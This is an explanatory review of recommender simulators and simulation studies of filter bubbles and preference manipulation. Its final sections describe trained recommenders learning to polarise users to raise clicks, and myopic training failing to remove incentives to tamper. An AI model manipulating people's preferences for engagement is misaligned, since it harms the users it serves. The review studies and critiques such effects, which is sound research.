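The sum over hidden states also indicates how hard it is to notice a change in preferences from outside. Suppose the recommender shows the example slate twice and cannot observe interests. Under the absolute-value version of the update, the user picks cooking both times with probability

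$$0.297 \times (0.75 \times 0.313 + 0.25 \times 0.282) \approx 9.1\%$$

where 0.313 and 0.282 are the chances of picking cooking after interest has risen or fallen. If interests never changed, the figure would be 8.8%. An analyst who had only this statistic would need roughly a hundred thousand pairs of choices to detect the difference reliably, although the user's interest moved by 15% in a single step.

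### Chocolate and kale

In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues designed an environment in which short-term and long-term engagement conflict. "Chocolate" items are immediately appealing but gradually lower the user's satisfaction; the paper's examples are manipulative, provocative or distracting content. "Kale" items are less engaging at the time but raise satisfaction.

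The model tracks a running balance $p$ of kale over chocolate and converts it into a satisfaction level $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_{t+1} = \beta p_t \pm 1, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau p}}$$

The sign is plus for kale and minus for chocolate, $\beta$ sets how slowly past exposure fades, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the balance affects satisfaction. Expected engagement is $8s$ for chocolate and $2s$ for kale, so chocolate always produces more immediate engagement. In the main experiment, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.25.

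A user who starts with satisfaction of 0.5 gives 4 units of engagement for chocolate and 1 for kale. If the recommender shows only chocolate, engagement eventually falls to about 0.6 per step. If it shows only kale, engagement rises to about 1.8. Alternating the two does better than either, averaging 2.6 per step. The best policy shows kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate once it is high enough. In this example, a long-horizon policy raises satisfaction only as far as maximizing engagement requires.

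A reinforcement learner has trouble finding this policy because it must estimate the total future value of each action. Chocolate's immediate gain is offset by a later loss, so its total value is close to kale's at every level of satisfaction. The learner also cannot observe satisfaction directly. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the satisfaction signal, the estimated values of chocolate and kale became practically indistinguishable over most of the range, and the learned policies were very poor. Real platforms may be harder still, since satisfaction appears to change over months, and Mladenov and colleagues estimate a relevant horizon of up to 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

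Their remedy is to make the recommender repeat each choice for several steps. If kale is truly better by 0.3 but each estimate can be off by up to 0.5, the learner may still rank chocolate higher, because errors in opposite directions can shift the estimated gap by up to 1. If the recommender must repeat each choice five times and kale stays better by 0.3 each time, the true gap grows to almost 1.5, which is large enough to detect if the errors do not grow too. However, the recommender also reacts more slowly. If an action's value changes by at most $L$ per step, repeating actions $k$ times loses at most $2kL/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is small when users change slowly.

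In the experiments, repeating actions improved the learned policies' performance, nearly doubling it at best. Penalizing the recommender for switching helped less, and too large a penalty was worse than none.

If a policy doesn't learn to manipulate simulated users, the environment may not reward manipulation, or it may do so but the learner couldn't distinguish the benefit from noise. A researcher can check by writing a manipulative policy by hand and measuring how much reward it collects.

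### When exploring users' interests pays

In a third example in the RecSim paper, users have fixed interests that the recommender cannot observe. The recommender suggests one document at a time and has to work out from clicks which topics a user likes. Ie and colleagues compared five strategies in two versions of this environment. In the "high affinity" version, users' choices depend more on their interest in the topic than on the document's quality, while topic interest matters less in the "low affinity" version.

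| Strategy | Average click rate, low affinity | Average click rate, high affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.86% | 14.97% |
| Greedy, treating every user as average | 9.59% | 17.56% |
| Q-learning with a table | 8.24% | 20.16% |
| Q-learning with a neural network | 9.64% | 23.28% |
| UCB1 | 9.76% | 25.17% |

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. UCB1 is a bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to each topic's click rate and shrinks that bonus as the topic is shown more often. The greedy strategy uses the choice model and the population's average interests but isn't designed to learn about the individual user.

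UCB1 beats the greedy strategy by only 0.17 percentage points when affinity is low, which leaves hardly any reason to explore, but by 7.6 points when affinity is high. A paper that reported only one version could have concluded either that exploration is essential or that it is a waste of effort. The measured value of exploration depends on how much topic matters to the simulated users, which the developer decided.

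### Training on one kind of user and testing on another

RecSim runs evaluation separately from training, and the developer can give the evaluation users a different distribution of interests, transition model or choice model. Ie and colleagues compare this with using separate games for training and testing in video-game research, which shows whether a program has merely memorised its training games.

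The SlateQ paper trained policies on the assumption that users compare all the items on a slate at once, then tested them on users who scan from the top and give each position 65% as much attention as the one above it. If the top position gets full attention, the cooking video from the earlier example has a 30% chance of a click there but only about 13% in third place. SlateQ's long-horizon policies still beat the myopic one on these users, even though the policies were not trained to account for position.

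Alignment researchers could copy this useful feature directly by training a model on one population of simulated people and testing it on another. But both groups of users in the slate paper had the same interests, which changed in the same way, so the test covered errors about how people choose from a slate but not errors about how the slate changes them. Swapping the transition model would be more informative for research on preference shift, since that is the part the theorists disagree about.

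### RecSim NG

Google's second version, *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), makes the simulator a *probabilistic program*. The developer still writes ordinary code that generates users and their choices, but the software can also take a record of behaviour and calculate how probable that record is under the code, and how the probability would change if each parameter were slightly different.

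RecSim NG can learn a simulator's parameters from data by adjusting them until the recorded behaviour is as probable as possible. For instance, if a user picked cooking over politics in eight out of ten two-item slates, the multinomial logit rule fits best when cooking's value exceeds that of politics by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. RecSim NG automates the same calculation for models with many more parameters.

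RecSim NG can also infer users' hidden states, such as their interests, from their choices. It alternates between estimating these interests with the current parameters and using the estimates to improve the parameters. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) describes this as running the simulation "in reverse" and suggests using it to judge the quality of people's experience on a real platform.

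In the paper's demonstration, users have fixed interests, and their satisfaction rises when the best item on the slate improves and falls when it gets worse. Dissatisfied users become less likely to choose anything, until they have effectively left. The program correctly recovered how sensitive users' satisfaction was to these changes. However, the data came from a simulator with the same structure as the model the program was fitting, and the program could observe satisfaction directly. The demonstration shows that the method works when the model is right, but real users may not follow the model.

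The new version also has a different example of a rule for changing interests. After a user consumes an item with features $F$ and quality $q$, their interests $S$ become

$$S + \lambda q\,(F - S) + \text{noise}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast interests move. Good items draw the user's interests towards them and bad items push them away. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $F = 1$, an interest of 0.5 moves on average to 0.55 after an item of quality 1 and to 0.45 after one of quality −1. In the original environment, what the user already liked determined the likelier direction of change, and quality had no effect on it. Two environments from the same group therefore disagree about whether someone who loves cooking will lose interest after a run of bad cooking videos. For good items, the NG rule is the averaging rule that De Pasquale and colleagues used, with some noise added.

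RecSim NG can also simulate many interacting parties. One example has 2,000 users and 80 content providers, who together offer 400 items in each of 300 periods. Providers whose items attract more users get to produce more items. A myopic recommender, which always shows users the closest match to their interests, gives popular providers a growing share of the catalogue, and users with unusual tastes find less and less that suits them. A recommender that moderately boosts struggling providers achieves an average total benefit of 161.34 per user, compared with 130.77 for the myopic one. Larger boosts reduce the benefit because the recommended items are too far from what users want.

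Users' interests never change in this example. Users see a narrower range of content because the supply narrows, and a simulator with a single user and a fixed catalogue would not show this effect.

### RecoGym and T-RECS

Rohde and colleagues released RecoGym, a simulator of online advertising, in 2018. Its users browse on their own and occasionally receive a recommendation or an advert. Developers can configure how users respond but, as Ie and colleagues point out, cannot make a user's state change. RecoGym can therefore be used to study which advert to show and how much to explore, but not induced preference shift.

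Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) wrote *T-RECS* to help researchers study recommender systems' effects on society, such as polarisation and the spread of misinformation. Of the 15 earlier simulation studies they reviewed, 12 used software written from scratch. When the results of such studies differ, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the theory or the code.

T-RECS provides the common parts of a simulation (users, items, content creators and a model of how they interact), along with standard algorithms and measurements. A basic simulation takes three lines of Python, so that social scientists with little engineering experience can run one. T-RECS is designed for studying users and creators as much as algorithms, whereas RecSim's developers mainly use simulated users to test which algorithm performs better. Researchers can also connect T-RECS users in a social network. Its designers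 checked the toolkit by using it to replicate two earlier studies.

Lucherini and colleagues argue that such simulations are good at revealing unintended effects, because outcomes emerge from many interactions and researchers need not build their expectations into the starting assumptions. Their argument fits surprises such as the disappearance of niche providers, which results from interactions that are hard to predict by reasoning alone. It is weaker for changes in preferences, because somebody still has to write the rule for how a recommendation affects a person. Researchers can use shared software to remove accidental differences between studies, but not to determine which rule is right.

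### The case for stylised models, and the objection

RecSim's designers did not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it. They also advised against using its environments as benchmarks, except in research on the specific effect that an environment represents. Some later work has still used them to test new methods, including *FedSlate* (2024), which used the chocolate-and-kale environment. RecSim's code was last updated in January 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

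In the 2019 post that announced RecSim, Mladenov and Hsu defended simple models by arguing that abstraction is often critical to science. A developer can model only the aspect of behaviour under study. The chocolate-and-kale model leaves out nearly everything about people, which made it possible to trace the learner's failure to noisy satisfaction and small differences in value. Mladenov and Hsu also hoped that companies could use such models to share what they know about their users without releasing private data.

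The simulator's numbers seem arbitrary. In *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a student project on hotel recommendation, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2020) complain that RecSim's users and items are too simple and that its starting distributions are unlikely to be accurate without enough data. They have a point, because the slate paper does not base its 14 low-quality topics, its evenly spread interests or its update rate of 0.3 on measurements of people.

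They instead replayed real sessions from the booking site Trivago and rewarded the recommender for naming the hotel the person had clicked. A recommendation has no effect on what the user does next, so this environment cannot represent a change in preferences.

The importance of the arbitrariness, like that of realism, depends on the simulator's purpose. It only slightly weakens the finding that a learning algorithm can fail when satisfaction is slow and noisy, but it would invalidate a forecast of engagement on a real site.

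In their 2021 post on RecSim NG, RecSim developers Mladenov and Hsu write that only calibration to observed data can close the gap between simulation and reality. The toolkit's tutorial *RecSim NG Dealing With Uncertainty* warns that simulating individual clicks precisely is still extremely hard. The main obstacle it names is observability, because people's decisions depend on factors such as mental state, past experience and personality, while a platform's logs record mostly clicks.

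## Simulation studies of filter bubbles and why they disagree

Between 2017 and 2021, four groups of researchers used simulated users to study whether recommenders narrow what people consume, and reached different conclusions. Two groups blamed the feedback loop, in which a system learns from choices it has already influenced. A third found that users narrow their own choices and that recommendations reduce this narrowing. The fourth found a bias towards popular items that appeared immediately and then, on average, stopped growing. The simulated users' underlying tastes stay fixed in all four studies, so they measure changes in what users consume and can't show whether recommenders change users' preferences.

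### Learning from its own recommendations

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrived at every step, and each user consumed one item they hadn't consumed before. Users knew, on average, 98% of the value an item would have for them, but they also favoured items near the top of the recommended list. They multiplied each item's known value by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its position in the list, and picked the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place therefore needed more than six times the known value of the top item to be picked over it.

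The researchers compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' tags to a user's past choices (content filtering), and one used what a user's social contacts had consumed. A fourth used matrix factorisation, which infers a vector of tastes for each user from the record of who consumed what. The last two, included for comparison, were a random recommender and an "ideal" one that was given users' true preferences.

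Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each watched three videos and two of those videos are the same, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user according to the recommender, then subtracted the index that the pair would have had under ideal recommendations. People with similar tastes should share many items anyway, so only the excess counts as homogenisation.

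When a recommender trained only once, the overlap between users rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step, all the recommenders except the random one raised the overlap above the ideal, without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got the least value were generally the most homogenised. However, the single-training runs began with 50 steps of random recommendations and the retraining runs with only ten, so retraining was not the only difference.

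Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran a similar loop on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, starting with a million real ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on all the ratings so far, had simulated users pick films from its lists, and added estimated ratings for those picks to the data. With all three algorithms they tested, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue.

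The researchers also tracked the mix of genres in each user's record with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 if the mix stays the same and about 0.09 if it goes from half drama and half comedy to 70% drama and 30% comedy. The genre mix in users' records moved steadily away from where it started, and men's and women's records converged. Women's records changed more than men's, and women had supplied only a quarter of the ratings.

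This doesn't mean that women's tastes changed, because the simulated users chose films by their position in the list and had no tastes to change. Mansoury and colleagues write that the shift is in the system's representation of people's preferences, not in the preferences themselves.

### Users who narrow their own choices

In Chaney and colleagues' model, users know almost everything about the items, and the recommender learns from their choices. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) instead assumes that users have to find out what they like, while the recommender starts with information about how much people in general value each item.

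Their 200 items lie on a circle, and each user consumes 20 of them. Trying an item reveals its value and hints at the values of similar items nearby. The paper illustrates this with four items, each with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. A user who tries one and gets a value of 0.5 now expects 0.25 from its neighbours and 0.125 from the item opposite, so the user stays nearby.

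If the value is −0.5 instead, the user expects −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from the item opposite. A user who cares only about the expected value moves across the circle. A cautious user may still stay among items they don't enjoy, because they are less uncertain about the neighbours, whose variance has fallen to 0.75, than about the opposite item, at 0.94. In the model, users subtract half the variance times their risk aversion $\gamma$ from the expected value, so they stay if $\gamma$ is above 4/3.

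Aridor and colleagues define a filter bubble as a user's consecutive choices moving closer together over time, and this happened even without recommendations. With recommendations, users learned about good items elsewhere on the circle, so their choices narrowed less. But everyone received the same information about what people generally value, and the overlap between users' choices, measured by the Jaccard index, rose. When neighbouring items' values were unrelated, recommendations did not affect narrowing.

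Narrowing wasn't always bad for users. Among users who were indifferent to risk and received no recommendations, those who made less varied choices tended to be better off, because someone who has found a good region has little reason to leave it.

In this model, as in Jiang and colleagues' model of runaway interest, narrowing starts with the user. There is no feedback loop, since the recommender already has the information it needs and never learns from clicks. Chaney and colleagues' users have almost nothing to discover, so a recommender can't broaden what they consume by informing them. Each group left out the process that drives the other's result, so the findings are compatible, and neither simulation can show which process matters more on a real platform.

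### Test users with no preferences

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), Yao, Halpern and colleagues used deliberately unrealistic users to isolate the recommender's effects. If a simulated user picks at random from every slate and likes everything, any trend in what they see must come from the recommender.

They first tested matrix factorisation on MovieLens, continuing real people's histories for 150 steps. The first recommendations were much more popular than the films in a user's history, but the popularity of later recommendations declined for almost everyone. Some of this decline may reflect the size of the catalogue, which had fewer than 4,000 films. The system could not recommend a film the user had already chosen, so users gradually ran out of popular ones.

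The researchers also tested a large production recommender with millions of items. Each simulated user started with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. The first recommended item was at about the 83rd percentile, and the average was still about the same after 50 steps. Individual runs varied, and popularity trended upwards in 41% of them.

Yao and colleagues updated the user's history after each choice but never retrained the model during a run. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict Mansoury and colleagues, who retrained in every round. The finding is consistent with Chaney and colleagues' single-training runs, where homogenisation faded after the first few steps.

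### Different measures of narrowing

The studies also differ in what they measured.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Users whom the recommender considers similar | Jaccard index, relative to ideal recommendations | Retraining makes users too alike |
| Mansoury and colleagues | A user's record now and at the start; men's and women's records | Kullback–Leibler divergence between genre mixes | Individual records drift; men's and women's converge |
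| Aridor and colleagues | One user's consecutive choices; different users' choices | Distance on the circle; Jaccard index | Recommendations reduce narrowing but make users more alike |
| Yao and colleagues | Items one user consumes over time | Popularity | A jump at the first step, then little or no growth |

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) tries to separate a narrowing of what each user consumes from growing similarity between users. It represents each genre as a number. Between-user diversity is the variance of users' average genres, and within-user diversity is the average variance of the genres each user consumes. If one user watches genres −3 and −1 and another watches 1 and 3, between-user diversity is 4 and within-user diversity is 1. If both switch to genres −1 and 1, between-user diversity falls to 0 while within-user diversity stays at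 1.

In a simulation of 1,000 users by Anwar and colleagues, recommenders based on past consumption pulled everyone towards the mainstream. The average diversity within each user's consumption hardly changed, because people with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range and people with niche tastes a wider one. Anwar and colleagues also designed a recommender that increased both this diversity and the differences between users, so broadening each person's choices doesn't have to make people more alike.

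### One line of code

Researchers who use the same measure, the Jaccard index, can still get opposite results. While building T-RECS, Winecoff and colleagues tried to replicate two published simulations, one by Chaney and colleagues and one about how content goes viral. Both papers described their methods in great detail, yet the replications took months of trial and error. Implementation choices that looked minor often changed the results a lot.

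One of these choices was how to pair users. Chaney and colleagues used the recommender's estimates of users' preferences, which change whenever it retrains. Winecoff and colleagues initially assumed that the pairing used true preferences, which seemed sensible because the pairs would then stay the same throughout a run and across recommenders. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds.

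Suppose Ann and Bob love cooking videos (C), Cara and Dan love politics videos (P), and each watches three videos. The learning recommender wrongly classifies Ann as similar to Cara and Bob as similar to Dan.

| User | Watches with the ideal recommender | Watches with the learning recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | C1, C2, C3 | C1, C2, P1 |
| Bob | C1, C2, C4 | C3, C4, P3 |
| Cara | P1, P2, P3 | C1, P1, P2 |
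| Dan | P1, P2, P4 | C3, P3, P4 |

The average Jaccard index then depends on who is compared with whom:

| Pairing | Ideal | Learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences (Ann–Bob, Cara–Dan) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Recommender's estimates (Ann–Cara, Bob–Dan) | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| All six possible pairs | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

A researcher could conclude from the same viewing records that the recommender makes people less alike, more alike or neither. Pairing users by the recommender's estimates of their tastes also tends to bias the result towards homogenisation. The recommender learns people's tastes from what they watch, so it is likely to rate two users as similar because they have watched the same videos.

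Winecoff and colleagues ran their replication 400 times. When they paired users as Chaney and colleagues had, all the recommenders homogenised users more than the ideal one did. When they instead paired users by true preferences, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised them less than the ideal recommender, which homogenised them far more than random recommendations did.

Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, but the reversal weakens the original claim about similar users more than the claim about users in general. Chaney and colleagues had also paired users at random, and every recommender except the random one still produced more overlap than the ideal. Matrix factorisation could well produce too little overlap between similar users and too much between randomly paired ones, as one would expect from a system with only an imprecise estimate of each person's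 tastes.

The lesson for alignment testbeds is to measure a system's effect on simulated users by the users' true state, not by the system's own estimates of that state.

### When a simple simulation is enough

Despite these problems, Winecoff and colleagues defend unrealistic simulations such as Schelling's model of segregation. Laboratory experiments also leave out most of real life to isolate a cause, and adding realistic detail can make the cause harder to identify.

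Lucherini and colleagues add that causal questions are hard to answer by studying real platforms because all parts of the system change together. Nobody can observe how the same users would have changed under a different algorithm.

This defence works for claims that a mechanism *can* produce a pattern, provided the pattern disappears when the researcher removes the mechanism and survives reasonable changes to everything else. Aridor and colleagues come close to this standard. The narrowing disappeared when they set the correlation between neighbouring items to zero, and they also varied risk aversion and how much tastes differ between people. Yao and colleagues need only the recommender to be realistic, and in their second test they used a real one.

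The defence doesn't cover claims about how common or how large an effect is. Chaney and colleagues write that their findings have "implications for any live recommendation platform", but their evidence comes from 100 simulated users who strongly favour the top of a list, and the result for similar users depends on how one pairs them. This evidence gives platforms a reason to check for homogenisation, but they can't use it to predict how much they will find. Aridor and colleagues also slightly overstate their case when they say their model explains why real film viewers' choices narrowed even without recommendations. The model offers one possible explanation, but something else, such as boredom with searching, might produce the same pattern.

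### Has practice improved?

Newer studies are more open and thorough. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, published their code and data, used four datasets, and measured accuracy, coverage, diversity, popularity bias and fairness over repeated rounds of retraining. They found that two re-ranking methods for countering popularity bias can keep working over time if configured well. But their simulated users choose uniformly at random from a list of 30 items. Random choice is fine for studying an algorithm's tendencies, as in Yao and colleagues' work, but it is a weak basis for advising companies on which recommender to use.

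Even thoroughly reported results can be interpreted in different ways. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening with eight recommenders retrained monthly. They varied the share of choices that came from recommendations from 0% to 100%. By the end, users who relied more on recommendations mostly spread their consumption more evenly. The difference was clear on Last.fm but slight on Amazon. Over time, however, consumption became less even at every share of recommended choices. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop narrows what people consume.

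However, the evenness of consumption also declined at 0%, where nobody follows recommendations, so the recommender can't have caused that decline. A more likely cause is the rule for unaided choices, which draws 40% of its candidates from the user's own past favourites and another 40% from generally popular items. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different shares at the same point in time. This comparison mostly favours recommendations, much as in Aridor and colleagues' model.

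Their measure of individual diversity, the Gini coefficient, is also questionable. It is 0 when a person consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. Because it covers only items the person has consumed, it ignores how many different items they consumed. Someone who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, or perfectly diverse, while someone who plays nine artists once each and a tenth 11 times scores 0.45.

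Results also depend on the algorithm. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), LightGCN made users much more alike, while ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a user's past choices, made users less alike when they followed most of its recommendations. A finding about one algorithm may not hold for recommenders in general.

Researchers have recently begun to check simulated users against real ones. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested the common practice of giving every simulated user the same choice model. They trained recommenders on a year of film ratings from 2,461 people, simulated the next two years under 14 versions of the choice model, and compared the results with what the same people then rated. With the ItemKNN recommender, no single version was the best match to a person's mix of genres for more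 than 26% of people.

Giving each person their own best-fitting version helped very little. The largest gain in similarity between simulated and real genre mixes was from 0.873 to 0.878 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the researchers had picked each person's version using the same two years of ratings. The scale is not very informative, because the simulated and real records both include everything the person rated beforehand, and even random recommendations reached 0.864. On a stricter test, whether any simulated choice matched a film the person really rated that month, the best combination succeeded in about 4% of months. The choice model that did best on this test was often the worst at matching genres, so researchers have to decide which aspect of behaviour their simulation should get right.

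In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), the same researchers, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, then tested how long a fitted simulation stays accurate. They studied 1,262 Last.fm listeners aged 12 to 25 at the start. They fitted a choice model to six months of each person's real listening and simulated the next four years. The simulation began to diverge from real listening within months. For 13-year-olds, the similarity between simulated and real genres fell from 0.68 to 0.58 after a year and 0.50 by age 17. Alternative music's share of the new artists they really listened to fell from 17% to 13%, while its share in the simulation stayed at around 22%.

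The researchers expected the simulation to lose accuracy mainly for children, whose tastes change fastest, but it became less accurate at every age they studied. Some of the mismatch may come from music people discovered through friends or trends, which the simulation left out. Most of the decline came in the first two years, the length of Barlacchi and colleagues' entire simulation.

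## Simulation studies of whether long-horizon training produces manipulation

The simulated users in those filter-bubble studies had fixed tastes, so a recommender could not learn to change them. In other simulations, recommendations change users' tastes, and researchers test whether a recommender trained for long-term engagement learns to exploit this. It often does, but usually in environments that the researchers designed so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement.

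### When tampering pays

Consider a made-up example. A user clicks on item A with probability 0.4 and on item B with probability 0.2. Each time the recommender shows B, the user's later chance of clicking on A rises by $d$. If the recommender shows B $k$ times and then A for the rest of $h$ steps, the expected number of clicks is

$$0.2k + (h-k)(0.4 + kd)$$

A myopic policy always shows A and gets $0.4h$ clicks on average over $h$ steps. Showing B for the first $k$ steps and A afterwards changes the expected total by $k\,[d(h-k) - 0.2]$, because each showing of B loses 0.2 clicks immediately and adds $d$ clicks to every later showing of A. Tampering therefore increases expected clicks only if $d$ exceeds $0.2/(h-1)$, which is about 0.007 for 30 steps and 0.022 for 10.

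With $d = 0.03$ and 30 steps, the best plan is to show B eleven times if the chance of a click can't exceed 0.75, which raises expected clicks from 12 to 16.07. With 10 steps instead of 30, the best plan is to show B twice, which raises expected clicks only from 4 to 4.08. Clicks are random, so a learner would need to try each plan about 3,000 times to detect such a small gain.

In a simulation, the researcher chooses both $d$ and $h$. The remaining uncertainty is whether the learning algorithm finds the profitable plan.

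### Myopic learners that act as if they planned ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that myopic training, which is meant to remove any reason to tamper, can fail as a safeguard. The paper calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it is present but not revealed. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, for example because the learner hasn't had enough training.

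The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step, while always defecting averages −0.5. A truly myopic agent still defects because it doesn't count the later point.

Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate had often collected more reward by the time they were compared, so the procedure copied them and cooperation spread. Cooperation spread more with large populations and frequent comparisons.

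A standard myopic Q-learning agent also failed in three of five runs, even without a population. It cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed earlier cooperation, and it attributed the reward for the earlier move to the later one.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks accurately sooner, and users' interests changed sooner and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so a test of less accurate recommenders would have missed it.

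Companies may run a similar selection process without describing it as selection. For example, a company that trains myopic recommenders but keeps whichever version retained the most users over three months is selecting for long-term effects.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so if one learner changes its users, another gets the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the ordinary level, but it didn't work in the news simulation.

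### Profile, polarise, satisfy

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. It observes only how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many of those the user clicked.

The simulation has five kinds of user. The "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror them, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the other side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than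 1, capping that chance at 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can entrench people.

Tampering can increase total clicks even if it entrenches the user only slightly. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing article at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks. The recommender recovers this loss over the remaining 29 steps if the article makes the user about 2.6% more likely to click on left-wing articles, for example 41% of the time instead of 40%.

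The trained recommender learned a three-phase strategy for every partisan user. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles to identify what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles, which the now more polarised user clicked often. It used the same strategy on four kinds of user that were not in its training. For the centrist, whom opposing articles don't affect, it recommended what the user already liked.

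A crude alternative earned a similar number of clicks. It recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with the source that had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept converging on the tampering policy even though others earned about as many clicks. The result also suggests that a designer could rule out deliberate tampering without losing many clicks. The alternative isn't harmless, though, since its random phase shows a partisan user three or four opposing articles on average.

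Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's formal definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can test for this by training a second recommender with that effect switched off and comparing the two. A difference wouldn't prove harm, since a recommender that learned to *avoid* polarising articles because they drove users away would also meet the definition.

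### Predicting shifts before deployment

Carroll and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could predict how a new policy would change people's preferences and train the policy to avoid unwanted changes. To check the predictions, they needed users whose real preferences they knew, so they wrote a set of simulated "true" users by hand. A second simulator learned about these users only from records of their behaviour.

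A true user's preferences are a direction in a two-dimensional space, and all users start near 130 degrees. The slates a user sees shape what they expect to see in future. The user then adopts preferences that balance enjoying this expected content against enjoying things by their present standards. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. They also made users choose less randomly near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can gain engagement by moving users there.

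Carroll and colleagues trained the learned simulator on 7,500 records and validated it on another 2,500. Each record was ten steps long, and the records were collected under a mixture of policies. They contained slates and choices but no preferences. A neural network predicted the user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed choice model turned these into a probability of choosing each item. Training adjusted the network until those probabilities fitted the users' choices.

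The researchers forecast the effects of a new policy by repeatedly sampling a choice from the network and adding it to the history. On the validation records, the network predicted preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the users' true rules, even when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong.

### Safe shifts

A designer can't tell from a forecast whether a change in preferences is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define bad changes by measuring how far a policy departs from two outcomes they consider reasonably safe. One is no change in preferences, and the other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which they call the natural shift.

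Their measure values the items a user chose under the policy by three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have had after a natural shift. In an example with the earlier user, the initial preferences are 2 for cooking and 1 for politics, and the natural shift, under random recommendations, would have moved them to 1.8 and 1.2. One policy leaves the initial preferences unchanged and shows a cooking video, while another moves them to 1 and 2 and then shows a politics video.

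| | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged user, cooking video | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Shifted user, politics video | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

Both policies get the same engagement, but the sum is lower for the policy that changed the user. Carroll and colleagues trained "penalised" policies to maximise this sum instead of engagement alone. The next table shows session totals for policies trained and tested on the true users.

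| Policy | Engagement (current preferences) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy without a penalty got the most engagement but had the lowest combined score. It moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences.

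The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, it is a 30% drop and leaves engagement below the plain myopic policy's 5.71. The penalised policy's high combined score is unsurprising, because the policy was trained to maximise that score.

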